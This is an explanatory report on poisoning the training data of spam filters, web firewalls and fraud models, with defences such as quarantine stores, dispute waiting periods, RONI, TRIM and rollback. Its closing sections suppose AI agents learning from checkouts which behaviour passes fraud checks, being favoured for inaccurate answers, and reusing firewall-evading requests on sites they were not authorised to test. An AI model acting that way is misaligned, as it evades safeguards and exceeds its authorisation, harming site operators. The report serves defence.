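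Rare words, such as the name of a supplier or a project, often mark an email as legitimate, and their scores change the most. In the experiment, 101 attack emails in a training set of about 10,000 made the filter useless to most people. The filter labeled many legitimate emails "spam" or "unsure", and a user who has to search through those folders saves no time.

The attack was more conspicuous than the 1% figure suggests, because the attack emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other emails combined. A limit on email length would have stopped this version of the attack.

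Such a limit would do less against a narrower attack on one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use, including the competitor's name. With 300 attack emails and 5,000 ordinary ones, guessing 30% of the words correctly changed the filter's decision on 12 of the 20 target emails.

### The same risk in firewalls and fraud models

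ModSec-AdvLearn is less exposed to this than a spam filter because ordinary words don't enter the model unless they trigger a CRS rule. An attacker could still fill blocked requests with text that triggers an unreliable rule, such as one that apostrophes often set off. If the operator trains on those requests, the rule's weight may go up, and customers with an apostrophe in their surname would be more likely to be blocked. Legitimate requests that trigger the same rule would limit the effect if the training data contain enough of them. A classifier that reads the full text of a request can also learn from words that trigger no rule.

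In payments, card testing could have this effect without anyone intending it. Suppose that in one month a small charity receives 1,000 genuine donations of a few euros each, and card testers make 1,500 attempts on its donation page. If the operator correctly labels all the attempts as fraud, 60% of the charity's payments in the training data will be marked as fraud, and a model trained on them may start declining genuine donors. This could happen even before retraining, because some systems use the number of recent frauds at each merchant's terminal as an aggregated feature. Someone could also do this deliberately to harm the charity, though they would need a large supply of card details.

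An operator can reduce this risk by checking the false positive rate separately for each merchant or page, since 1,000 donations would hardly change a large payment processor's overall rate. It can also limit how much one campaign contributes to the training data. Training on variants that the operator generates avoids most of the problem, because the attacker doesn't choose their irrelevant content.

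### What an update reveals

When an operator retrains a model on logged interactions, a sender can learn something about the log by submitting the same input before and after the update and comparing the results.

SpamBayes, for example, starts each unknown word at a neutral score and adjusts it as emails arrive. Suppose that score is 0.5 and counts as much as one email. If the next training set contains the word in only one email, the score becomes (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 if that email is spam and (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 if it is legitimate. Anyone who could read the score before and after training would learn that an email containing the word had arrived and how the recipient had classified it.

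A learned allowlist can reveal similar information through its accept or reject decisions alone. If a surname field rejected the letter "ø" last week and accepts it today, the firewall has probably trained on requests that contained it. This leak does little harm by itself, but an attacker could use the same comparison to check whether a planted request had reached the training data.

Fraud models usually train on so many payments that adding one more would hardly change any decision, but adding a group of similar frauds could change several. If a kind of payment always passed before an update and fails afterwards, the fraudster may conclude that cardholders reported the earlier payments, and switch to another kind. That conclusion could be wrong, because the model may have changed for unrelated reasons. If the fraudster sees only whether each payment was approved or declined (hard labels),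 they notice a change only when it moves a payment across the threshold, so the most informative test payments are those that barely passed before.

Operators can make this comparison less useful by hiding scores and combining many changes in one update. Smaller updates reveal more about each example, so a model retrained every hour on a few hundred interactions leaks more about each one than a model retrained every month on millions. But waiting longer between updates also gives attackers more time to use any way past the old model that they have already found.

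## Checking logged interactions before they reach training

Suppose a thief buys a €150 gift card with a stolen card on 1 March. The fraud model approves the payment and the cardholder doesn't notice, so the purchase looks honest in the interaction log. An operator can place about ten controls between that record and the next released model. Some examine the record and others the finished model, and nearly all delay the update or throw away honest data.

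### Separate stores

Many programs and employees can usually write to a production log. A separate training store accepts copies only through one import program, which also keeps a history of every change. This protects against someone who later alters records, including their labels, but it doesn't help with the gift-card payment, whose record was misleading from the start.

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of network attacks in four stages. To keep it from forgetting earlier attacks, they saved a sample of old examples, called a replay memory, and mixed it into each later stage. They tested what a simulated attacker could do with write access to this memory but no access to the model.

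When the attacker gave every example saved in the detector's memory a wrong label, the detector's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, even with a memory that held only 1% of each class's training data. The attacker corrupted the whole memory, so the result doesn't mean that a detector would fail if 1% of its labels were wrong.

An operator would notice that collapse immediately. In a less noticeable attack, the attacker gave some saved examples a particular packet timing pattern and labelled them harmless. Overall accuracy stayed at 97.8% or higher, but the detector learned to accept attacks with that timing. In six of nine measurements, an estimated 95% to 100% of these attacks passed. The other three estimates were an impossible 150% to 220%, because the method compares the error counts of two models instead of counting the attacks that passed. The exact rates are therefore unreliable,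 although the pattern clearly worked.

Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the memory against changes, auditing its contents and rechecking old labels from time to time. Using a separate store reduces accuracy only slightly and may add a few hours' delay, but it also gives the operator a second copy of customers' data to protect.

### Recorded origin and limits on each source

With each record, the operator can save the address, card and device it came from, the model version or rule that approved it, and who supplied the label. Saving this information doesn't block anything by itself, but an operator who later discovers a fraud campaign needs it to find the campaign's other records and the models trained on them. The information is less useful when a thief uses someone else's identity, because the thief's gift-card payment then appears to come from an honest cardholder, perhaps one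 with years of ordinary purchases.

Knowing the origin also lets the operator limit how many records it accepts from one source. Suppose a firewall learns from a window of 100,000 requests and takes at most 30 from any address. An attacker who sends 10,000 requests from one address then supplies only 0.03% of the data. With a addresses, a cap of c records each and a window of N records, the attacker's largest share is

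share = a · c / N.

| Addresses | Cap per address | Attacker's records | Share of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.03% |
| 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 1.8% |
| 60 | 8 | 480 | 0.48% |
| 225 | 8 | 1,800 | 1.8% |
| 600 | 30 | 18,000 | 18% |

Sixty addresses can therefore supply 1.8% of the window. To limit their share to 0.5% without lowering the cap, the operator needs a window of 1,800/0.005 = 360,000 records. For a website with 100,000 requests a month, that is more than three and a half months of traffic, much of which may be out of date.

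Even 0.5% poison may be too much, since that share let half the test attacks past an unfiltered allowlist in the *WAPP* username experiment. The averaging detector that Kloft and Laskov studied would withstand a larger share. Their easiest attack needed 5.5% of the traffic, which takes 184 addresses at 30 records each.

A cap on logged interactions per address is weak against distributed sources because it only sets the number of addresses an attacker needs. Someone who controls a few hundred hijacked computers already has enough, and a shop can't triple its customers to dilute the poisoned data. Lowering the cap also hurts honest users. If 3,000 students share one university address, a cap of eight removes nearly all of their interactions from the training data, and the firewall may later block what they type.

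A combined limit on records from all addresses that first appeared during the window would also help. If these addresses can supply at most 0.5% of a page's records, the attacker gains nothing from a sixty-first new address and has to prepare older ones months ahead. But on a page with mostly first-time visitors, this limit would also discard most of the honest data.

### A waiting period for disputes

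Waiting is the best check on the gift-card payment. If the operator waits eight weeks before treating an approved payment as genuine, the record becomes eligible for training on 26 April. A cardholder who finds the charge on a statement on 10 April can dispute it before then, and the record enters the training data labelled as fraud. Most of the compromised cards in Nguyen and colleagues' data were blocked within ten days, so waiting eight weeks should catch most late reports, though it misses fraud that nobody reports.

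With this wait, the newest genuine payments in the training data are eight weeks old. An operator could let confirmed frauds skip the wait so that the model learns about new frauds sooner, but the training data could then misrepresent new shops. For example, suppose a shop opened three weeks ago and has had 500 genuine sales and five reported frauds. The genuine sales are still waiting, so the training data contain only the frauds, and the model may learn to decline everyone who buys there. The operator could avoid this by holding back recent frauds until genuine sales from the same period are ready, or by removing the shop's identity from the fraud examples.

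Waiting helps less with a firewall, which receives no disputes, but it can still help because attack rules change. A request that passed the CRS on 1 March may match a rule added in April. Running the stored requests through the latest rules just before training would catch some old attacks with very little effort.

### Removing records that do harm

If the cardholder never complains, the payment keeps the label "genuine", but the operator can still test whether training on the payment makes the model worse. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which Nelson and colleagues proposed alongside their attack on SpamBayes, does this for one email at a time. It trains one filter on 20 random emails and another on the same 20 plus the candidate, then compares their mistakes on 50 other emails. It repeats this with five random draws and rejects the candidate if the average harm is too large.

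Each email from the dictionary attack caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more. Any limit between those numbers caught every attack email and none of the 120 ordinary spam emails in the test. Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. RONI failed against the narrower attack, which targets one expected email, because the harm appears only when that email arrives and the 50 test emails include nothing like it.

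The gift-card payment would probably pass RONI for the same reason. One payment changes a fraud model very little, and a test sample drawn from the log may contain no similar fraud. If the sample contains a similar fraud that is also wrongly labelled genuine, the new record will make the model's prediction match that wrong label, and RONI will count this as an improvement.

The method is also slow, because a window of 100,000 records needs 500,000 extra rounds of training at five draws per record. An operator could instead test groups of records, such as everything from one new merchant or one range of addresses. This would be faster and could reveal harm that no single record causes, but rejecting a group also discards any legitimate records in it.

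### Removing records that do not fit

Another kind of filter looks for records that the model fits poorly. TRIM fits a model to the data, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats until the selection stops changing. The operator has to decide beforehand how many records to keep.

This can go wrong, for example, in a model that estimates the usual payment at a shop by taking the average. Suppose five genuine payments of €20, €40, €60, €80 and €100 average €60, and an attacker adds two false ones. The operator knows that two of the seven are false, so TRIM keeps five.

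- If the attacker adds two payments of €300, the average of all seven is about €129. The false payments are the furthest from it, so TRIM drops them and gets the correct average of €60.
- If the attacker adds two payments of €90, the average is about €69. TRIM first drops €20 and €100, which moves the average to €72. Now €20 and €40 are the furthest away, so it drops those and takes €100 back. The average settles at €84.

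In the second case, TRIM discards two honest customers' payments and keeps both false ones. Its estimate is €24 too high, whereas using all seven payments would give an error of €9.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found the same problem in larger models. Their attacker chooses poisoned records that maximise

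α · damage − (1 − α) · risk of detection,

where α sets how much the attacker cares about damage. At α = 1 the attacker ignores the risk of detection, and at α = 0.1 stealth matters most. The researchers poisoned models trained on four public datasets, which covered loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. They then compared each model's error with and without a filter.

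At α = 0.1, most filters left the linear models less accurate than they were with no filter. Even when the attacker cared only about damage, some filters helped only while the poison made up less than about 15% of the data. An operator who never compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one could be reducing accuracy without knowing it.

The stealthy attacks did less damage, however, because poison that looks normal shifts the model less. A filter may therefore still be worth having if it forces attackers to use weaker poison. These models also predict numbers rather than classify payments as genuine or fraudulent, and the attacker knew all the training data. Fraudsters are unlikely to supply 15% of a large payment processor's records, but they could supply that much of a small website's.

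A small set of records known to be clean mostly helped. One filter, DUTI, finds the training records that cause the largest errors on this clean set. It did well on three of the four datasets and poorly on house prices. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a filter, BayesClean, which needs neither a clean set nor an estimate of the amount of poison. It rejects records that lie too far outside the model's plausible range, which widens when the data conflict. BayesClean beat most of the other filters once poison exceeded 20% to 30%, but so far only its developers have tested it.

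### Letting different weeks vote

A learned firewall can also compare its traffic across time. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues divide a long recording of network traffic into short slices and train a small model on each. Every model then votes on every packet, and the system removes packets that too many models label abnormal. If an attack lasted one afternoon, the model trained on that afternoon's traffic may treat it as normal, but models trained on other slices can still flag it.

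The recordings covered about 500 hours, and splitting them into slices of three to five hours worked well. Cleaning the training data this way raised the average detection rate about fivefold for two detectors of unusual traffic.

Splitting 500 hours of traffic into five-hour slices gives 100 models. Suppose the system keeps a request unless more than half of the models classify it as abnormal, and one example is enough to make a model accept similar requests. An attacker then needs only 50 requests, one in each of 50 slices, to get the attack into the training data. Fifty requests over three weeks would hardly show up in the traffic. If each model required several examples from different addresses, the attacker would need more requests and more addresses.

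The voting limit can't solve this alone. If the system removed everything that more than 20% of the models classify as abnormal, the attacker would have to reach 80 slices. But the system would also remove an honest kind of request that appears in only 70 slices, and the firewall might later block it. Cretu and colleagues intend to remove some harmless rare content, such as the random parts of cookies (small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser), because it carries little information about normal use of the site.

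For attacks that persist, Cretu and colleagues suggest that several organisations exchange their models of abnormal traffic. A request that looks normal at one site but abnormal at another then gets further checks. This works poorly if only one site is under attack, since the others are unlikely to have seen anything similar. They also suggest sending suspicious requests to a closely monitored copy of the server, which shows whether the requests do any harm. An honest visitor whose request goes there only has to wait longer, but the copy is too slow to handle all traffic.

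### What a human reviewer can find

People can review only a small part of the data. In the earlier example of a million payments with 80 unreported frauds, a random sample of 10,000 payments would contain fewer than one of the frauds on average. Checking that sample at two minutes per payment would take 333 hours. Reviewers therefore need a way to choose which records to open.

One option is to use drift detectors, which rank inputs by how far they differ from the model's training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied two of them with malware classifiers in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. In most tests, a person inspected the 500 most unusual programs out of a month's 4,103 or 6,212. An attack succeeded only if the malware passed the classifier and was not among those 500.

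The simulated operator also retrained on unusual programs, which let the attacker influence the training data. The attacker submitted harmless programs containing a particular pattern and later added the same pattern to malware. A reviewer who checked the labels would find nothing wrong, because the submitted programs were harmless.

The contribution of the poisoning is less clear. When the pattern changed up to 50 features of Android apps, it got 71% to 72% of malware past an unpoisoned classifier. Adding 4,000 poisoned apps to the training data raised this to 87% to 88%. On the other dataset, the strongest patterns got 96% to 100% of malware past the classifier without any poisoning, so poisoning could add at most 4 percentage points.

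Adding more poisoned programs sometimes made the whole attack less successful. Some of the drift detectors learned a compressed description of every training program, and as poisoned programs accumulated, these detectors placed them further from ordinary harmless software. Malware with the same pattern then looked unusual again, so the detectors sent it to the reviewer. This isn't a reliable defense, because it depended on the type of detector and Yang and colleagues assumed that every added example came from the attacker.

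A drift detector would help with the gift-card payment only if the purchase looked odd. Many honest payments look odder, such as a customer's first purchase on holiday, and checking them would take up the reviewer's time. Showing the reviewer groups of similar payments would probably work better, because eighty night-time gift-card purchases on recently issued cards are much more suspicious together than one at a time.

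### A test set that strangers cannot reach

After training, the operator can test the new model on a fixed set of inputs with no live traffic in it. Staff can write the legitimate requests, make test purchases and generate attacks whose labels they know. Since outsiders cannot add to this set, an attacker who introduces an error into the training data cannot introduce the same error into the test.

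Such a test should stop an update that has done broad damage, like that caused by the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. It won't find a weakness that none of its inputs triggers, and it needs many inputs. If a model blocks none of 300 legitimate inputs, the operator can be fairly confident that its false positive rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 legitimate inputs without an error.

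One overall score isn't enough either. In Ariffin and colleagues' test data, one type of attack made up 2,059 of 227,723 records, so a detector that missed every one of them would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. The operator should set a minimum detection rate for each kind of attack or fraud, and a maximum false positive rate for each important group of customers.

Test purchases by staff differ somewhat from real customers' purchases, and a fixed set of them becomes more outdated every month. A second test on recent traffic would show how the model treats current customers, though some of the traffic will be mislabeled. If the two tests give conflicting results, the operator should find out why before releasing the model. That investigation can take days.

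### Looking at what the new model would admit

Attackers often poison training data to make a model accept something it used to reject. The operator can check for this by running the old and new models on the same stored inputs and listing the inputs that only the new one accepts. If the old firewall blocked 2,000 of 100,000 requests and the new one would admit 150 of those 2,000, a person can read all 150 in an afternoon.

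Learned allowlists are even easier to compare because the operator can compare the rules directly. If the username field now accepts a slash, someone can ask why any username needs one. This check would stop much of the contamination in the *WAPP* experiments, including poison that leaves the false positive rate at zero.

The list is harder to judge for payments, because the operator rarely learns whether a purchase that the old model declined was fraudulent. The comparison also misses the gift-card fraud, because the old model had already approved it. It also can't reveal a hidden pattern that the attacker hasn't yet used in a blocked attack.

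Patient attackers can spread the change over many updates. If each of twelve releases admits 50 slightly stranger requests, no single list may look alarming, but together the releases admit 600. The operator should therefore also compare each new model with an older version that people have examined thoroughly. A list of newly blocked inputs is useful too. For example, it would show if the new model was going to decline a small charity's donors after a wave of card testing.

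### Trial running and rollback

The new model can next score live inputs while the old one still makes the decisions. This trial shows how many customers the new model would block before it blocks any. It should catch attacks that try to make a filter block honest users, as well as ordinary programming errors. It provides little information about evasion, because attackers see only the old model's decisions and adapt to those.

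Suppose the trial lasts two weeks and begins on 26 April, when the gift-card record becomes eligible. The new model takes over on 10 May. Its newest genuine payments were eight weeks old when it was trained and are ten weeks old by then. Anyone who knows a way past the old model has had two more weeks to use it.

If the operator discovers a problem after release, it can limit how long the damage lasts by returning to an earlier version, but the immediately preceding one may be no better. With a new release every two weeks, an operator that discovers the gift-card campaign on 20 July has already released six versions trained on the campaign's records. It has to go back to the version of 26 April, which was trained on genuine payments no newer than mid-February. A better repair is to remove the campaign's records and retrain, using the old version only until the new one is ready. Both steps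 require the operator to have kept the old models, the training data for each and the origin of every record.

Restoring an old model doesn't change the card's aggregated features, so the operator must remove the €150 purchase from them separately. An attacker may also remember what the older version let through.

### Never training on outside interactions

The strictest control is to keep all outside interactions out of training. Then nobody can poison the model through its inputs, although employees and suppliers could still poison it in other ways.

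This is practical for some firewalls. Developers can write an allowlist for a site with a few dozen fields, and the operator can generate its own attacks to harden a classifier, as Montaruli and colleagues did. The drawback is the work of keeping up with site changes and finding attacks that the operator's own tools don't produce.

A fraud model can hardly avoid outside data, because genuine payments come from customers. In practice, the strict option means training the model once on old, carefully checked payments and never updating it. Its performance can then fall sharply. Over three years without updates, McFadden and colleagues' hardened malware detectors averaged less than half of their first-month F1 score, though malware may change faster than fraud does.

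Freezing a fraud model makes sense only if poisoning would cause more missed frauds than letting the model go out of date. Suppose a bank faces 2,000 frauds a month and its model catches 90%. If freezing the model lowers that rate by one percentage point each month, the bank misses 20 more frauds in the first month, 40 more in the second and 1,560 more over a year. Poisoning would have to cause more than 1,560 extra missed frauds of similar value in that year to justify freezing. That seems unlikely for a large bank that waits for disputes and checks its releases, but a small operator with few records and nobody to review them might reasonably update its rules by hand and buy its model from someone with more data.

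## Interaction logs held by security vendors and AI developers

A small operator that buys its fraud model or firewall usually lets the vendor see some of its traffic, and the vendor may train on that traffic. AI developers can end up with similar records when people use their products to shop, test websites or find out why a payment failed. The operator can clean its own training data, but it has little control over the records that vendors and AI developers hold.

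### What vendors learn from all their customers

If an attacker probes a hundred shops once each, each shop has little evidence of an attack, but a vendor that protects all of them sees all hundred probes. The vendor can warn the other shops by sharing the attacker's address. Fastly's *Network Effect Threat Report* describes a feed of such addresses, the Network Learning Exchange, which covers all customers of Fastly's firewall and draws on 4.1 trillion requests a month. Of the addresses it flagged between April and June 2023, 69% had targeted more than one customer, according to Fastly's figures in The Hacker News (2023).

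That share probably overstates how often attackers move between sites, because Fastly has more chances to notice an address that attacks many customers. Fastly also reports that the feed flags 54% of attack traffic in advance, so individual sites would still have to recognise the rest themselves.

Under its August 2026 documentation, Fastly may combine attack data from different subscribers to detect future attacks and improve its services, as long as the result doesn't identify any subscriber. These terms seem broad enough to let Fastly train models on the combined data, but they don't show that it does. The firewall removes some sensitive fields before it uploads a request, and customers can choose others to remove.

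Cloudflare's *Stop attacks before they are known* (2022) describes a model trained on millions of attacks that the company's hand-written rules had caught across its network. The model scores each request from 1 (almost certainly malicious) to 99 (likely clean). Cloudflare's *Announcing WAF Attack Score Lite and Security Analytics for business customers* (2023) puts the training data at hundreds of millions of requests, both clean and malicious. Before the general release, Cloudflare said this approach would give small sites the same protection as the largest ones.

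The rules also determined which requests counted as clean, so an attack they missed could enter the training data as legitimate traffic, much as an undetected fraud does at a bank. The model can still detect attacks that the rules miss. Cloudflare reports that in October 2022 the model recognised an attack on a newly discovered flaw in Apache Commons Text, a widely used software library, before the rules blocked it. This is a single example chosen by the vendor, so it doesn't show how often the model does this.

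Payment companies pool data too. Stripe's *Stop fraud without stopping growth* describes a fraud model trained on data from millions of businesses and puts the likelihood that Stripe has seen a payment's card before at 92%. Stripe may therefore already have a card's history when a thief tries it at a second shop. Stripe's *Privacy Policy*, last updated in April 2026, lists training AI models to protect against fraud among the company's uses of personal data. Stripe may also collect what someone types into a checkout form without completing the purchase, so an abandoned attempt can leave a record.

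Flinter (2026), in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model*, describes a model that Mastercard is training on billions of anonymised transactions and plans to train on fraud and chargeback data as well. Mastercard now maintains thousands of separate models and hopes the new one will reduce that number. This would save work, but an error in one shared model could affect more markets than an error in one of the separate models.

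Mastercard's *How anonymized and aggregated transaction data powers new AI models* describes removing account details, locations and merchants from the data used to train the ready-made fraud models that Mastercard offers banks. This protects customers, but it may make poisoned records harder to trace unless Mastercard keeps a separate record of where they came from.

### When one contributor is dishonest

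The antivirus industry learned early that a false report can spread from one company to others. Krebs on Security (2015) describes an experiment in which a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal, a service that shares data on suspicious files with security companies, that Kaspersky's software had detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, other companies had declared all ten dangerous, apparently relying on a competitor's verdict instead of checking the files.

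Customers can supply labels to some firewall vendors as well. Cloudflare's *Bot Feedback Loop* explains how enterprise customers can report requests that its bot detector scored wrongly, including attempts to test card numbers. Cloudflare analyses the reports and uses them to train its next model. It advises customers to leave traffic in a report if they aren't sure it was scored wrongly. This may help Cloudflare find more mistakes, but it also adds doubtful labels, so the quality of the training data depends heavily on how well Cloudflare checks them.

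Testing provides a second check. Cloudflare's *Evolving our machine learning to stop mobile bots* describes selecting a new model if it improves on the previous one in most test datasets. The model could still do worse on the others. Cloudflare then tests it on live traffic before letting it affect customers.

Banks can't easily pool their payment records because customer data are confidential. In federated learning, each bank trains a copy of a shared model on its own payments and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. In a common version, a central server averages these changes and sends each bank the updated model. Swift (2025), the cooperative that runs a messaging network for banks, carried out trials with 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions. Swift reports that in the federated learning trial, the shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds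 as a model trained on one institution's data. Before adopting such a model, a bank would want to see a test on real payments and a false positive rate.

Zeng and colleagues point out that the server can't check the data behind a participant's changes. Suppose 13 banks have equal influence and 12 of them raise the weight for a sign of fraud by 0.10. Criminals control the thirteenth bank and want the average to fall by 0.10 instead. They have to send a change x such that

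(12 × 0.10 + x)/13 = −0.10,

which gives x = −2.5. That is 25 times the size of an honest change, so the server could easily notice it. If the server limits each change to 0.10 in either direction, the criminals can only reduce the average from 0.10 to about 0.085.

The limit helps less with a rare kind of payment that the other banks have never seen. If those 12 banks send no change for it, the criminals can lower its weight by 0.10/13 ≈ 0.008 each round, or 0.77 over 100 rounds.

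Experiments have mostly measured overall accuracy. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) tested attacks designed to keep malicious changes close to honest ones. It reports accuracy losses below 0.2% in most tests and up to 1.52% for spam detection when the attacker controlled at most 1% of participants. But one bank in a group of 13 makes up nearly 8% of the participants, well above that 1%.

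*BRFID* (2026) tested a larger share of attackers, with one of three participants giving false labels to its training data. The shared detector of network attacks stayed stable at every poisoning rate tested. It was a forest built from the participants' decision trees, so trees from the honest participants may have outvoted the attacker's. The attacker's own model also lost much of its accuracy, which would help a server identify the attacker. An attacker who mislabelled only one rare kind of fraud would be harder to identify this way.

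### Agents that learn from checkouts

When an AI agent shops for its user, it sees whether each order goes through. If its developer stores these sessions and trains on the successful ones, the next version may learn which behaviour fraud models approve, even if nobody intended this.

Suppose users ask an agent to buy a €45 teapot. The agent can check out as a guest or sign in to the user's account with the shop. Both are legitimate, but the shop's fraud model has less data on guests and declines 20% of their orders, compared with 5% of signed-in orders. The developer records 600 guest sessions and 400 signed-in sessions, then trains the agent's next version to imitate only the sessions that ended in a purchase.

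That leaves 480 guest sessions and 380 signed-in ones, so the signed-in share rises from 40% to 44%. If each version reproduces the mix of choices in its training data, the ratio of signed-in to guest sessions grows by a factor of 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19 each time the developer repeats the process. After ten rounds, the agent signs in 79% of the time.

The developer never had to mention fraud, because a declined payment counted as a failure just as a sold-out item would have. FRAUD-RLA also rewards its learner for approvals, but its researchers set out to study evasion.

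Signing in is harmless, and the shop would probably welcome it. However, the calculation does not include honesty, so if agents that answered inaccurately passed more often than those that answered truthfully, this training would favour inaccurate answers.

All of this is inferred from how such training works, and the figures are invented. It doesn't show that any developer trains an agent this way. The effect might also be weak, since most honest purchases go through anyway and a lesson from one shop may not apply at another. Lessons would carry over better among shops that use the same payment processor's fraud model.

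The effect could be stronger when people ask agents to test their own websites. If the task is to find requests the firewall doesn't block, the agent learns directly from the reward which requests pass. The owner may have authorised a test of only one site, but many other sites use the CRS, so the agent could later apply what it learned to them.

Agents also make the operator's records harder to interpret. In Biometric Update's *Feedzai adds AI agent detection to digital banking fraud prevention*, Pedro Barata of the fraud-prevention company Feedzai says that personal and malicious agents can look very similar. Feedzai reports that banks using its technology detected 44% more fraud in their riskiest sessions without more false positives. That figure is for a system that combines several signals, and it doesn't measure how often the system can tell an honest user's agent from a criminal's.

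Fraud teams may also have less information. According to a webinar recap in The Paypers, a shop may lose location and device data if the customer never visits its site directly. A model trained on what remains might flag every agent as suspicious or, after many honest purchases, underestimate the risk from anyone who uses a popular agent.

### Blocked requests pasted into assistants

A web developer whose form has stopped working may paste the blocked request and the firewall's log entry into an AI assistant and ask what went wrong. A shop employee may do the same with a declined payment. These conversations can contain more than a prober sees, because they may include the score and the rule that matched. The employee may also say whether the customer was honest. If the assistant suggests a correction and the user reports that it worked, the conversation also records a version that passed.

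The type of account largely determines what an AI developer may do with the logged data. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT and Claude accounts unless the user had opted out. By default, they did not train on data from their business products or from companies that connected their own software to the models. Anthropic had extended its retention period from 30 days to five years for consumers who allowed training. Developers change these terms, so an employee who handles payment data should check the current ones for the exact product.

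An employer's agreement with an AI developer doesn't protect data that an employee sends from a personal account. Turning off training doesn't stop the developer from storing the data. In the webinar that The Paypers summarised, Mark Barlow of the fraud-prevention company Ravelin warned that sending transaction data to unapproved outside models creates privacy and security risks. Often the employee doesn't need to send real data. To find out why a rule rejects an apostrophe, a web developer can replace the customer's surname with an invented one that also contains an apostrophe.

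### Remedies and who controls them

The operator can't carry out most of the remedies alone, because someone else holds the records.

| Remedy | Who has to carry it out | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Terms that restrict training | The vendor or AI developer | Negotiate them, and turn off data sharing where possible |
| Signed agent identification | The AI developer | Check signatures and give unsigned agents extra checks |
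| Replica sites for training | The AI developer | Provide a test copy of its site |
| Exclusion of security-related sessions | The AI developer | Label refusals clearly enough to recognise |
| Deletion | Whoever holds the log | Request it, and send less data in the first place |

Terms are easiest to use when the operator is already a paying customer. For example, AWS's *Opting out of using your data for service improvement* says that the company may use customers' event data to improve Amazon Fraud Detector. Customers can opt out only if they manage their accounts through a separate service, AWS Organizations. A shop has less influence over the developer of an agent that visits its site. It can forbid training in its site terms, but it may never have dealt with the developer directly and would struggle to find out whether the developer had complied.

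With signed identification, the developer signs each request with its secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. This stops a criminal from passing off a home-made bot as a well-known company's agent, but not from opening an account and using the real agent. Signatures also help the operator with its own training, because it can store agents' sessions separately and compare their fraud rates with those of other customers.

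An agent can practise filling in forms and placing orders on a replica site without learning how a real shop's fraud model behaves. But if the replica runs the CRS, the agent still learns about rules that protect real websites. And if the replica never refuses an order, the agent won't learn what to do when a real shop declines one. The developer could make the replica refuse some orders at random and reward the agent for stopping and asking its user. These refusals would reveal nothing about a real classifier, and the agent would have less reason to try again with different details.

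Excluding sensitive sessions takes more than removing those that ended in a decline. In the teapot example, the declined sessions were removed, but the agent learned what passed from the remaining ones. A developer would have to exclude approved payments too, or train only on the steps before the agent submits the payment. For website testing, it would have to leave out both the blocked requests and the ones that passed. The agent would then get less practice at completing purchases and tests, though replica sites could make up for some of this.

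Deleting a transcript prevents later training on it but doesn't change a model already trained on it. As with a poisoned fraud model, the developer may have to retrain an earlier version without the transcript. Filtering transcripts before training takes fewer resources, but *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering training data may not remove all of its influence on a language model.
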